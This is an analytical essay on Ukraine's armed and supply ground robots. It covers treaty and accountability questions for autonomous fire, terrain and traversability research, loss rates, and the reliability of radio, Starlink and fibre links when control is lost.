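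A treaty would also be hard to verify. A software change could make a compliant Droid break the rules, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside. Wartime pressure could also drive states to leave the treaty. In 2025 Ukraine moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined. A ban on autonomous fire against people would probably restrain Ukraine more than Russia, at least during this war.

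That drawback is smaller than it looks, because Ukraine fights largely among its own civilians and already claims to follow much of the rule. A treaty could do more in peacetime, when armies write contracts and governments approve exports. Ukraine's state arms exporter already advertises the Droid abroad, and a buyer could want it to guard a border or a prison.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack

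Suppose a crew leaves a gun in automatic mode and it shoots two soldiers walking towards it with their hands up. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* records that the CCW experts have long accepted that the law places duties on states and individuals, "not machines". Blame could therefore fall on several people and a government, but not on the robot.

The operator is the obvious suspect but may be the least guilty. His commander may have told him to watch three other guns, and a war crimes prosecutor usually has to prove intent or knowledge. An operator who saw the raised hands and did nothing is in serious legal trouble, but one who was looking at another screen probably isn't.

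The commander chose to leave the gun in automatic mode, so the case against him is stronger. Command responsibility would be hard to apply, because it holds commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and a robot cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor could instead charge him with launching an attack that he knew the weapon could not carry out lawfully. Much would depend on whether anyone had told him that the software does not recognise surrender.

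If the manufacturer, whether DevDroid or another company, hid such a defect, it deserves much of the blame, though engineers who never knew where the gun would be placed are unlikely to have committed a war crime. The unit may also have altered the software in its own workshop. According to the American delegate, the CCW experts ran out of time to settle several subjects, including reviews of modified weapons. Such reviews matter in an army with about 200 models of ground robot.

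The state is the easiest to hold responsible, because international law makes it answer for what its armed forces do, whoever was at fault. It may owe compensation, but claims between governments can take decades, and a payment does not punish the officer who ignored the manual.

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can fairly be blamed for a weapon's choices once they are truly its own, because the programmer could not predict them and the commander did not make them. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2026) similarly argues that accountability requires meaningful human control, which includes users having a working understanding of the system.

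Sparrow's argument is too strong for the guns now at the front. A commander who knows that the software fires at every human shape can predict quite well that it will shoot a man with his hands up. He is responsible because he chose the conditions in which this would happen, even if he did not choose the victim. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody told the officer how the software behaves. Rules could deal with that by requiring a named officer to authorise automatic fire for each place and period, after signing that he has read what the software cannot recognise. The robot would also have to keep a record of its settings that somebody outside the unit could read.

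## Whether a machine can cross the ground without help

An armed robot has to reach a firing position no matter who decides to fire, and a supply robot has to reach the dugout, but many never arrive. Zinkevych wants a person to drive strike robots, while Kopach would let software drive supply robots on mapped roads. Their dispute depends partly on how well an operator or a computer can judge the ground. But a small vehicle can't cross some ground, whether a person or software is driving.

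### Mud, craters and wire

Ukraine's heavy black soil is one of the main obstacles for ground robots, according to Nazar, who commands a robot unit in the 108th Separate Assault Battalion. In Euromaidan Press' *"Future of war" meets Ukraine's black soil*, he says that after rain the soil clogs the running gear and leaves robots stuck. A wheel that loses its grip digs in until the hull rests on the ground, and a track packed with soil can jam. The same mud slows and tires a soldier, but he can pull his boot out and try the side of the road. In deep snow, a robot's hull can ride up on the packed snow until its tracks turn without gripping, whereas a soldier can usually wade through.

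Mud and snow also drain the battery, so Mykola's 20-kilometre robot can manage only a one-way trip in them. A robot with a flat battery is stranded. An instructor at Ukraine's 190th Training Centre says in LB.ua's *Our UGV is ready for anything — except being blown up* (2026) that ranges have grown in a year from 10 or 20 kilometres to 40 or 50, though those are presumably distances on good ground.

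In Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, Maksym Shtrul, a medical company commander whose unit evacuates wounded soldiers by robot, says a glide bomb can leave a crater about five metres deep in a road. A robot the size of a garden cart would probably roll if it slid over the edge, and it could not climb out even if it landed upright. A soldier could walk round the crater or scramble out on his hands and knees. Shtrul adds that a fallen tree can block a route with no way round it. A soldier can step over the trunk or squeeze past a wrecked truck, but a robot has to leave the road to get past the truck and risk the mines beside it.

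Robots can't cross rivers either. When soldiers of the 3rd Army Corps evacuated four civilians from a village near Lyman, a robot carried them only part of the way and a boat had to take over, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms*.

Slopes and rubble can tip robots over, especially with a heavy load on top. Rubble can also catch under the hull and lift the wheels off the ground. A soldier who stumbles on the same rubble can get up again. Speed makes tipping more likely, even on easy ground. Three of the 40 robots in an eight-hour race in Ukraine in May 2026 overturned at the first bend because their operators took it too fast.

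Wire damages ground robots by winding round an axle or pulling a track off its wheels, while a soldier on foot can lift his foot clear or cut the wire. The commander of the 92nd Brigade's robot company says it has had trouble with electric cable, loose debris and abandoned village power lines, according to an Asia Times report quoted in Isegoria's *If they ran 100 missions like that, 95 would fail* (2025).

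Soldiers dig trenches for their own use, and a robot can fall into one or get wedged between its walls. Tonya Levchuk of the Liberty Ukraine Foundation told the Lowy Institute that trenches will have to be wider, smoother and better covered from above. Changing the trenches may well be easier than building a robot that can handle narrow ones, though soldiers would have to do more digging within range of drones.

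A robot with legs could step over some of these obstacles. None of the 67 new ground robot models Ukraine approved in the first half of 2026 had two legs, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots*. The article says that wheels, tracks and four legs do better because they are simpler, cheaper and quicker to replace. Neither wheels nor tracks work best everywhere. One crew in the May race complained that its tracked robot drifted sideways on asphalt and struggled to gain speed.

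Nazar says that electronics overheat and weak parts fail, often on a robot's first mission, even when the model has done well in tests. He blames longer routes, unpredictable ground and continuous use, so these breakdowns have little to do with any one obstacle.

### What the operator cannot see

It is hard to judge ground through a camera. In a Modern War Institute article, Jorge Rivero describes spending forty minutes in an Afghan ravine in 2013, driving a Talon, a small tracked bomb-disposal robot, towards a suspected pressure-plate bomb. None of the robot's cameras gave a clear view down onto what the tracks were about to hit. His team and the soldiers guarding them sat exposed while he worked. They could see the whole scene only by raising a camera mast on their armoured truck.

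A person on foot judges depth with two eyes and by moving his head, and can test soft ground with a boot. An operator usually has a flat picture from a camera close to the ground, which shows holes particularly badly. From ten metres away, a camera half a metre up shows only the top five centimetres of the far wall of a ditch one metre wide, and that strip could pass for a shadow. From two metres it shows 25 centimetres, but at the 8 km/h at which Khartiia's crew drives, the robot would reach the edge in less than a second.

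A drone can see straight into the ditch, much like Rivero's mast but from higher up, but it needs tolerable weather. ArmyInform's *Evacuation of three wounded using a UGV* (2026) reports that the 47th Brigade evacuated three wounded men in rain and fog. The weather suited the mission but forced the operators to guide the robot blindly by coordinates. Darkness involves the same compromise. Small Wars Journal reports that units avoid driving in daylight because moving robots are easy to spot, so crews do much of their driving in the dark, when the picture is worst.

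Software has some advantages, since it can use lidar in the dark and does not have to reconstruct the ground from memory, but it makes other mistakes. Laser pulses bounce off tall grass, so a program that relies only on shape may treat a meadow as a wall. Still water can cause the opposite mistake because it looks flat and open. Stored maps also go out of date, as when Shtrul's crews plan a route in advance and a strike then makes the road impassable.

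The operator and the software can therefore disagree about the same patch of ground. In *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of research on the problem, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the operator relies on incomplete, delayed information while the robot measures the ground on the spot. An operator may refuse ground that the software rates as safe, or drive on despite a warning. They also say that experienced operators are better at predicting how a robot will behave, while beginners tend to be more cautious.

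### From laser pulses to a path

Traversability depends on the robot as well as on the ground. Feng and colleagues divide an estimate of traversability into a model of the terrain, a model of what the robot can do, and a standard for acceptable risk. A ditch that a two-tonne truck crosses easily could trap a supply robot. The acceptable risk also differs between a robot carrying crates and one carrying a casualty.

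*PIVOT* (Jiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a robot whose lidar produces a cloud of points, each marking where a laser pulse hit something. The software divides the ground into small squares and fits a flat surface to the points in each. It then scores each square based on its slope, roughness, height compared with its surroundings and density of points. The scored squares form a cost map.

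A second program searches the map for a path with a low total score. Suppose a square of short grass scores 0.1 and a square of scrub scores 0.6. A detour across 30 squares of grass totals 3 and a direct path across ten squares of scrub totals 6, so the robot takes the detour. If every way forward crosses squares that the software has marked as blocked, the robot stops.

Tall grass often stopped it. On a 221-metre grass section, the robot drove only 12 percent of the distance by itself when it used shape alone. Jiao and colleagues therefore added a fallback. When the robot finds no path, it sends images made from the lidar data to GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which predicts how much power, vibration and wheel slip to expect in the blocked area. Each prediction is a number from 0 to 1, and the software combines them:

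difficulty = 0.37 × power + 0.34 × vibration + 0.29 × slip

The weights reflect how closely each prediction matched measurements from earlier drives. Power gets the most weight because GPT-5 predicted it best. If the difficulty is low, the software lowers the penalty for crossing those squares and searches again.

With the fallback, the robot crossed all the grass by itself. Over five runs of a route of nearly 1.3 kilometres, the share it drove by itself rose from 59.6 to 97 percent, and interventions fell from 11 to three. The three must be per run, because the robot averaged 413 metres between interventions. They were for a closed gate in a fence, a fallen branch and a dummy of a person, all good reasons to stop. Without the fallback, eight of the 11 stops were unnecessary.

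The fallback improved the robot's performance but increased its time on the route from 45 minutes to 65. In the woods, the robot averaged less than 1 km/h. The fallback also needs an internet connection to reach GPT-5, so jamming would cut the robot off from both the fallback and its operator. A smaller onboard model might do the same job, but Jiao and colleagues did not test one.

*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to let a robot plan beyond the range of its own sensors. The software combines satellite images, lidar scans made from aircraft and ordinary map data into a map that rates each point from 0 to 1 for how easily a vehicle can cross it. It learned from 1,130 kilometres of drivers' GPS tracks, treating ground that somebody had driven on as passable and all other ground as unknown rather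 than dangerous. It plans a long route on the map, using 1 minus the rating as the penalty for crossing each point, and the robot uses its own sensors to deal with whatever it meets on the way.

The overhead map helped most with hazards that the robot could not see from the ground. Without it, the robot once climbed an embankment and came dangerously close to a lake, because the flat ground beyond was out of sight. Quarries are hard to detect from a vehicle but obvious from the air. When the robot came to a heap of sand that had appeared since the map was made, it stopped, marked the spot as hard to cross and found another way.

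The table puts both sets of trials on the same scale. Both used a Warthog, a wheeled research robot.

| Trial | Distance | Speed | Interventions per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues, shape of the ground only | 1.3 km, driven five times | About 1.7 km/h on average | 8.6 |
| Jiao and colleagues, with GPT-5 as a fallback | 1.3 km, driven five times | About 1.2 km/h on average | 2.3 |
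| Viswanath and colleagues, onboard sensors only | 1.9 km over four routes | Up to 7 km/h | 7.4 |
| Viswanath and colleagues, with the overhead map | 1.8 km over the same four | Up to 7 km/h | 1.1 |

Viswanath and colleagues' robot needed eight interventions in 5.8 kilometres across all seven routes, including three that were too risky to try without the overhead map. At that rate, a 20-kilometre route like the Lava regiment's would need about 27. A dispatcher could perhaps manage one such robot, but would struggle with several. Lava's robot had a fresh scan of its road, which must have made its job much easier. A unit would probably have to make its overhead map by drone and update it after every heavy bombardment.

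### What the trials leave open

Researchers disagree on what counts as an intervention. *FLINT* (2026) counts every stretch in which the operator switches the self-driving off, whatever the reason. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) counts one only if the robot is about to enter ground that could wreck it or has committed itself to a dead end. *TravSUITE* (2026), which tested a full-size all-terrain vehicle in snow, reports collisions separately, on the grounds that better planning can fix a robot that stops making progress but cannot undo a crash. With a nervous operator, the same robot would score worse on the first definition than on the second. Percentages from armies and manufacturers also mean little unless the source says when the operator was supposed to step in.

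Laboratory scores are a poor guide to how well a program drives outdoors. *FLINT* compared several programs on the same route on the same day. The program trained on labels drawn by people had scored best on a standard set of off-road images, but two programs that learned without such labels beat it outdoors. They drove 96.3 percent of the way by themselves, with seven interventions.

A robot can follow a sensible path and still need help because of the ground. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) describes a long drive in which five of eight interventions happened because the tyres slipped on wet ground, so better tyres would have prevented more of them than better software. Two others involved small trees in the sensors' blind spots, and in the last, the software had smoothed out tight turns between trees.

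Speed is another gap between the trials and the front, where every extra minute gives drones more time to find the robot. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) reports a full-size vehicle driving itself over rough ground at 18 km/h, but the vehicle had a survey of the terrain and obstacles, satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres, and a safety driver on board. Jamming would take away the satellite positioning. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that does all its computing on board and drives off road at 22 to 36 km/h. At higher speeds, its sensor data smears and its sensors don't reach far enough ahead for it to react in time.

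The computing power that worried RAND may be affordable, though not cheap. *TravSUITE* ran its mapping on a laptop with a powerful graphics chip. Such laptops typically sell for a few thousand dollars, which is a big addition to the price of an $11,000 robot, and lidar would cost extra.

### RACER and what followed it

DARPA's RACER programme, which began in 2021, tested off-road driving over much longer distances. Several research teams competed to write software for its buggies, which weighed about two tonnes. DARPA's *RACER's Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Navigate Third Test* (2023) reports that in March 2023 the vehicles drove 246 miles (396 kilometres) in the Mojave Desert in 24.6 hours, an average of 16 km/h. The vehicles were empty, and a safety operator followed in another car.

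The next experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was a better test of unfamiliar ground because the teams had never seen the site or any sensor data from it, and had no chance to practise. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), their vehicles completed more than 30 runs by day and night, covering over 150 miles (240 kilometres) at up to 48 km/h and crossing ditches and creeks. DARPA also began adapting the software to a 12-ton tracked vehicle.

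These distances are impressive, but DARPA's accounts of the two experiments leave out how often a person had to step in, even though fewer interventions were one of the programme's goals. A buggy 3.4 metres long can also drive over ruts and logs that would stop a smaller supply robot. RACER is good evidence that software can find its way across country without a prepared map, but weaker evidence that a Termit could do so in a shelled wood.

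In November 2025, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment sent the programme's buggies on long-range reconnaissance during a mock battle in California. DARPA gives no failure rate for the mock battle. The programme had ended its experiments by January 2026. DARPA says the software now works without GPS or mapped routes and that adapting it to new terrain takes a day, down from weeks. Research under the programme led to two companies, Field AI and Overland AI. The Fort Knox test followed in October 2026.

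### How many arrive

The officer who told the Lowy Institute that robots sometimes fail to arrive four times out of five blamed drones and rough terrain. AI Directory's *Ukraine expands ground robots amid drone kill zones*, which appears to report the same remark, says he was a marine talking about evacuation robots and also lists signal disruption as a cause. Neither account gives the share of failures due to each cause.

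A failure rate of four in five can't be typical of all missions. Ukraine recorded 31,398 successful missions in October 2026, so at that rate there would have been about 157,000 attempts and 126,000 failures. If only one failure in ten had led to the loss of a robot, Ukraine would have lost more than 12,000 robots in a month, over half of all the robots the ministry had contracted by August.

It is believable for the hardest evacuations. The Insider reports that a medical battalion lost six robots in six failed attempts to rescue a wounded soldier trapped in a Russian-held settlement. The seventh reached him 33 days after he was wounded and drove 64 kilometres, 37 of them after a mine had damaged one of its wheels. By contrast, NV's *Ukrainian marines evacuate wounded soldier from front line with ground robot* cites a marine brigade's account that a single robot carried a casualty over a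 difficult 26-kilometre route in August 2026. Units are more likely to publicise a rescue like that than a failure.

Loss rates vary just as widely. Supply robots near Pokrovsk lasted two sorties on average, according to The Insider, so each trip carried roughly an even chance of loss. The Khartiia commander's figure of three or four missions per robot near Kupiansk implies a loss on about 30 percent of trips. The 92nd Brigade lost two robots in 60 missions, or about 3 percent. These units worked in different places and at different times, so the gap may reflect the sector more than the crew.

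Outside analysts who count losses from photographs and videos had confirmed the loss of 207 Ukrainian ground robots and 71 Russian ones by 1 April 2026. That must be a small fraction of the total. Ukraine reported about 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year, and at Pokrovsk's loss rate it would have lost 11,000 robots. Pokrovsk was probably worse than most sectors, but even at the 92nd Brigade's rate the losses would have been over 700.

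### Terrain or drones

Drones destroy most of the Ukrainian robots that are lost, according to Rivero, and a soldier of the 3rd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal that FPV drones were the greatest threat. Neither gives a percentage. Attributing losses to drones also understates the role of terrain. If a robot bogs down at night and a drone finds it at dawn, the crew will record a drone strike, although mud stopped the mission.

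Ground that slows a robot increases the danger to it, even when it keeps moving. Nazar says that short distances can take hours. A ten-kilometre route takes an hour and 40 minutes at 6 km/h but five hours at 2 km/h, so bad ground can triple the time drones have to find the robot.

Trials far from the front come closest to testing terrain alone. The Insider reports that robots at a competition in Kyiv in February 2026 had to get past obstacles, find their way and film markers hung in trees, but it gives no results. LB.ua describes a contest at about that time, probably the same one, in which teams raced to collect points along a route. The K-2 brigade won the wheeled class, but LB.ua does not report how many robots finished.

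An earlier trial had more than 70 robots follow an unfamiliar ten-kilometre course under jamming. Defence Blog's *Ukraine runs largest ground drone trial yet* reports that most completed it, but that claim comes from Brave1, which ran the trial and promotes the industry. In the May race, the winners covered about 70 kilometres in eight hours, including stops to change batteries. Most of the course was asphalt, but several teams dropped out because their robots overturned, lost a track or lost communication.

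Most Ukrainian robots can probably cross ten kilometres of moderate ground when no one is shooting. That fits Rivero's view that drones are the main cause of losses, but doesn't prove it. The ground near the front is worse than any of these courses, and Nazar's unit has seen robots pass their tests and then fail on their first mission.

### Getting a stuck robot out

An operator with a working link can help a stuck robot by reversing along its tracks, trying a different angle or asking for a drone to look at the ground ahead. Shtrul's crews also have engineers on hand to advise. Software can alert the operator before the robot gets into worse trouble. *AnyTraverse* (2025) describes a system that calls the operator when its assessment of the ground is uncertain or the surroundings are unfamiliar, and the calls become rarer as it adapts to a place. Shelling would presumably make them more frequent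 again.

In most of the research trials, people intervened by driving the robot past the obstacle and switching the software back on, which a remote operator could also do. The closed gate is harder because a remote operator cannot lift the latch by steering the robot. Unless there is another way round, the robot has to wait or turn back.

Another robot can sometimes recover one that is stuck or damaged. Besides the 92nd Brigade's robot with a hook, the 93rd Brigade has one with a tow system for dragging damaged robots home and forks for picking up fallen drones. In the May race, teams were not allowed to touch their robots on the track. One crew whose robot overturned was disqualified for breaking this rule, and the other crews with overturned robots took nearly an hour to get them upright. An hour is a long time to stay in one place at the front, and the rescuing robot has to cross the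 same ground to reach a spot that Russian drones may already be watching.

People already beside a robot can help it. Wounded soldiers being evacuated on one of the Lava regiment's robots wiped mud and ice off its camera and watched the sky for drones. A supply robot has no passengers, so it gets this kind of help only if it breaks down near a friendly position.

Many repairs must be done by hand, such as refitting a thrown track, unwinding a cable from an axle, digging packed soil out of the running gear or changing a flat battery. Ukrainian brigades have workshops near the front that can do all of this within hours, but somebody has to bring them the robot. United24 Media's *Ukrainian soldiers show evacuation of their wounded robot comrade from the frontline* describes men of the 25th Airborne Brigade fetching robots that broke down near Pokrovsk before reaching their positions.

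Commanders decide whether to send soldiers to recover a robot. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone research centre, has complained that Russian commanders are afraid to lose expensive robots and find it easier to risk a soldier. Ukraine pays about $340,000 to the family of a soldier who is killed, which The Insider estimates would buy and deploy around 35 robots. Even on money alone, sending a soldier to recover a repairable robot makes sense only if his chance of being killed is below about one in 35.

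## What happens when the link to the operator fails

A robot can also be stranded on passable ground because its operator has lost contact with it. How often this happens depends mostly on the kind of link the crew uses. Once contact is lost, the robot follows the instructions it was given before it set out.

### Five ways to reach a robot

Every link carries commands to the robot and video back. Commands need very little capacity and live video needs hundreds of times more, so a weak link usually loses the video first. Jamming can also block only one of the two, because a jammer drowns out signals at the receiving end. A jammer close to the crew mainly blocks video, while one close to the robot mainly blocks commands, so an operator may see the robot driving towards a ditch but be unable to stop it.

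| Link | Hills and buildings | Jamming | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Often block it | Vulnerable | Short range, because the robot's antenna is low |
| Radio relayed by a drone | Rarely block it | Vulnerable on both legs | The drone's battery, the weather and enemy fire |
| Mobile network | Sometimes block it | Vulnerable | Needs masts with power near the front |
| Satellite | Block it only if they hide much of the sky | Hard to jam from the ground | Trees, and the provider's faults and decisions |
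| Fibre-optic cable | No effect | Immune | The length of the cable, and anything that cuts it |

The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* points out that hills and buildings disrupt radio links to ground robots more than links to high-flying drones. Even over bare, flat ground, an antenna one metre up loses line of sight to one on a ten-metre mast at about 17 kilometres, and trees or a low ridge shorten that a lot. Putting the second antenna on a drone 200 metres up raises the limit to about 60 kilometres. But somebody then has to keep a drone in the air for the whole trip, and if the Russians shoot it down, the crew also loses contact with the robot.

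Ukraine is planning a military mobile operator with its own 4G and 5G network, partly to depend less on a single satellite company, according to *Ukraine planning a national mobile carrier for military use* (Biggs, 2026). In February 2026, the cabinet still had to consider changes to the national frequency plan, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Military mobile operator* (2026).

An American engineer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Starlink crackdown cripples Russians* calls fibre optics and local wireless networks "incredibly simple and cheap" alternatives to Starlink. That is probably truer of a command post than of a moving robot. A robot lays its cable on the ground behind it, where a shell, another vehicle or the robot itself on its way back can cut it. A crew could instead bury a cable as far as a forward position and connect to the robot from there by a short radio link.

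Carrying several links helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three links each fail independently a tenth of the time, all three are down at once only a thousandth of the time. Radio, a drone relay and a mobile network don't fail independently, because the same jamming can block all of them, so a satellite terminal or a cable adds more protection than a fourth radio link.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

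Buildings shortened the control range of the Uran-9, a tracked combat robot with a 30 mm cannon, when Russia tested it in Syria. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, reported the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*. The designers had intended a range of several kilometres. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, it fell to between 300 and 500 metres among low-rise buildings, which put the crew in the control vehicle within reach of the fighting they were supposed to avoid.

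The crews also lost control of the robot 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. A robot can wait for a minute almost anywhere, but it will probably be destroyed if it waits an hour and a half in a dangerous place, so it needs different rules for short and long failures.

The Uran-9 had only "limited autonomous capabilities" once the signal was lost, according to a report by the British arms company BAE Systems cited in Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (2019). Defence Blog's *BAE Systems criticizes Russia’s modern unmanned ground vehicle* adds that the same report noted delays after the operator gave the command to fire. BAE competes with Russian manufacturers and may have had reason to exaggerate, but Anisimov, who worked for the Russian ministry, had little. Russia adopted the robot anyway in January 2019, according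 to Keller's *Russia’s Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway* (2019).

### What half a second costs

Even a working link adds delay. Suppose the camera, video compression and screen together take 200 milliseconds, an alert operator takes 260 to react, and the link takes 40 to carry the picture to the operator and the command back. The total is half a second. At 10 km/h, the robot travels about 1.4 metres between the moment the camera captures an image and the moment the operator's response arrives.

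The 40-millisecond delay is realistic for Starlink. In *The Starlink Robot*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) put a Starlink terminal on a small wheeled robot and drove it through a city at about 3 and 7 km/h, roughly the pace of robots at the front. At both speeds, most signals took 35 to 45 milliseconds to go out and back, with occasional spikes of 60 to 70 milliseconds at the higher speed. On wide, open roads the round trip took 20 to 40 milliseconds. Under trees it often rose to 40 to 100 milliseconds.

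For driving, these differences are small. A spike from 40 to 100 milliseconds adds only 17 centimetres to the 1.4 metres. The rest of the half-second matters more. At 8 km/h, an operator who recognises a ditch only from two metres away has 0.9 seconds before the robot reaches it, and the delay leaves 0.4 seconds of that for braking. Halving the speed leaves 1.3 seconds for braking but gives drones twice as long to find the robot. Onboard braking software avoids this compromise because it doesn't wait for the operator.

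The delay affects aiming more. In half a second, a soldier running across the view at 10 km/h moves 1.4 metres, nearly three times the width of his body, and an FPV drone at 100 km/h moves 14 metres. An operator aiming by hand has to guess where the target will be. If software on the robot keeps the gun on the target, the delay affects only the decisions to fire and to stop. But a heavy Browning fires about eight to ten rounds a second, so it would still fire four or five more rounds after a man on the screen raised his hands.

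Dropouts make driving harder than delay does. A Starlink terminal changes satellites about every 15 seconds, or about 600 times in a two-and-a-half-hour trip. Liu and colleagues found these changes almost seamless under open sky. Under trees, the terminal has fewer satellites available and may connect to a poor one or briefly lose service. Crews hide robots under trees because drones can't see them well there, so the robots are often where the link is worst.

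The wounded man's robot had a much worse connection, losing Starlink every five metres. Over 1.7 kilometres, that makes about 340 dropouts in two and a half hours, or one every 26 seconds. Starlink terminals switch satellites at a similar interval, which suggests that some of those switches were failing, though jamming or a damaged terminal could have had the same effect. Liu and colleagues took their measurements on streets without jamming or shelling, so their figures are closer to the best a crew can hope for than to an ordinary night at the front.

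### Dependence on Starlink

Ukrainian crews put up with these faults in Starlink because nothing else works so well in so many places. A Ukrainian engineer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown* says there is "nothing else like it" but also calls it "not very reliable out of the box", and units modify their terminals to make them sturdier. The terminals are partly protected from jamming because their signal points up at the satellites, while jamming mostly travels along the ground. Even so, Russia has reportedly been able to disrupt Starlink extensively for about a year, according to heise's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path*.

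Slow data is a common complaint. Shephard Media's *Ukraine’s ground robot army still finding its feet* describes the communications behind ground robots as not fit for the task. UA.News' *Міноборони України намагається дізнатись причину обрізання Starlink для ЗСУ* reports that in October 2026, airborne units near Huliaipole cancelled some missions because they had trouble controlling their drones, which they blamed on a limit on Starlink's data speed. On a ground robot, slow data gives the operator a coarse or frozen picture.

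The whole network can also fail. In July 2025 a software fault at Starlink cut off users worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that "Starlink is down across the entire front" (Forces News, *Starlink outage cuts off Ukrainian frontline drone units during overnight global disruption*). A robot that relied on Starlink alone would have stood still for the whole outage, time in which it could have driven 20 kilometres at 8 km/h.

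Somebody can also restrict the satellite service on purpose. On the night of 14 October 2026, terminals using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose connection above about 160 km/h. Reuters reported that the White House had told the Pentagon to restrict Ukraine's access, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). A senior American official denied that President Trump had asked for the restriction, and the White House called it a technical malfunction. Service returned to normal on 24 October, but in November Ukraine reported the same limit over Russian-occupied territory. SpaceX, which runs both services, denied making any change, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Zelenskiy escalates criticism of SpaceX over speed caps*.

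No ground robot comes near 160 km/h, so the limit itself could not stop one. The Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka reports that ordinary Starlink terminals in Ukraine have had a lower limit since early 2026, at first 72 km/h, so they now mainly serve ground robots and bomber drones that carry supplies. Its report appears in Greek in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026). Units told Oboronka that ordinary terminals also failed during the October trouble, which disrupted some supply runs by ground robots. It is unclear whether the restriction on Starshield caused those failures.

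The November limit is more worrying for ground robots than the speed it set suggests. A Ukrainian defence ministry source told journalists that it applied throughout occupied territory and nowhere else, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine seeks explanation on Starshield speed restrictions from US*. If that is right, whoever controls the service can change it by location. They could also switch it off in occupied territory, and a robot sent to attack a dugout there would then lose its link even at walking pace.

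Ukraine does not know whom to ask about the limits on Starshield. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*, President Zelensky said the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had told him the US government controlled Starshield more than SpaceX did, but his own team believed SpaceX had imposed the limits. Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX, also said the US government controlled Starshield. He added that without Starlink the Ukrainian front line "would collapse immediately".

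### What Russia lost in February 2026

Russian forces used thousands of smuggled Starlink terminals until the end of January 2026, when SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry introduced a "white list" of registered devices and blocked the rest, according to blue News. Russian soldiers then had trouble supplying the front by ground robot, according to pro-Russian sources cited by The Insider. In March a Ukrainian battalion commander said soldiers now accompanied many Russian robots. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink* reports that these soldiers steered with handheld consoles and were therefore exposed to the drones the robots were meant to keep them away from. WSFL-TV's *Elon Musk flipped a switch* reports that in other cases soldiers carried the loads themselves.

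Much of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in showing that the block worked. But the disruption was probably real, since pro-Russian war bloggers had also been reporting outages and were angry when Russia's defence ministry claimed that the block had no effect.

The disruption was not permanent, though, if Ukraine's claim of more than 4,000 hits on Russian ground robots by late November is right. Soon after the block, Kolomychenko (2026) argued in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?* that Russia could replace Starlink. Ukrainian military intelligence told RBC-Ukraine that Russia's first substitute could not provide stable video. According to Euromaidan Press' *It’s ass*, the substitute ran on five geostationary satellites that mostly served civilians in Russia.

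Geostationary satellites also add delay because they orbit at about 36,000 kilometres. The picture and the command together travel some 144,000 kilometres, which takes 0.48 seconds at the speed of light. With the same camera and operator as before, the total delay is over 0.9 seconds, during which a robot moving at 10 km/h travels 2.6 metres. Russia is also building a low-orbit network called Rassvet. Brovdi expects the Russians to have their own network along the whole front within a year, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Warns Russia Could Build Starlink Alternative Soon*.

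Musk's prediction looks exaggerated given Russia's experience. Russia lost some positions because it lost Starlink, but its front held. However, Ukraine now sends far more of its supplies by robot than it did even in February, so it would have more to replace if it lost Starlink.

### Stop, turn back or drive on

A robot first has to detect that it has lost the link, usually with a timer that restarts whenever a command or a routine check signal arrives. A limit of a fifth of a second will make the robot halt at every brief interruption, while a limit of ten seconds lets a robot moving at 10 km/h drive 28 metres with nobody in control. A crew can use two timers, one that makes the robot slow down or stop almost at once and another that starts a longer-term plan after a minute or two.

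Stopping leaves every further decision to a person and is the right response to most short gaps. In a long gap, however, the robot remains wherever the link failed. LB.ua paraphrases the Achilles operator as saying that robots without video "can stop in dangerous places and be lost". Stopping also endangers a wounded passenger, who goes on bleeding while the robot waits for instructions.

Turning back is often better. A robot that retraces its tracks for 50 metres stays on ground it has just crossed, and it may reach a place where the link still works. The operator then loses control only briefly before he can look at the picture and decide what to do. The robot has to remember its path without satellite positioning, which is easier over 50 metres than over five kilometres, and it must avoid hitting anything behind it. Going all the way home without a link saves the robot but leaves the soldiers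 at the position without water, and the operator can't choose between the two.

A robot that continues on a planned route after losing contact carries out a decision that a person made before departure, and the crew can no longer change that decision. THeMIS, a robot made by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics, can complete a route this way, and Tencore's AI KIT is meant to do the same. If Russian soldiers capture the dugout that the robot is supplying while it is out of contact, it will deliver the ammunition to them. Limiting how far or how long the robot may continue would reduce that risk, particularly if it then stopped under cover.

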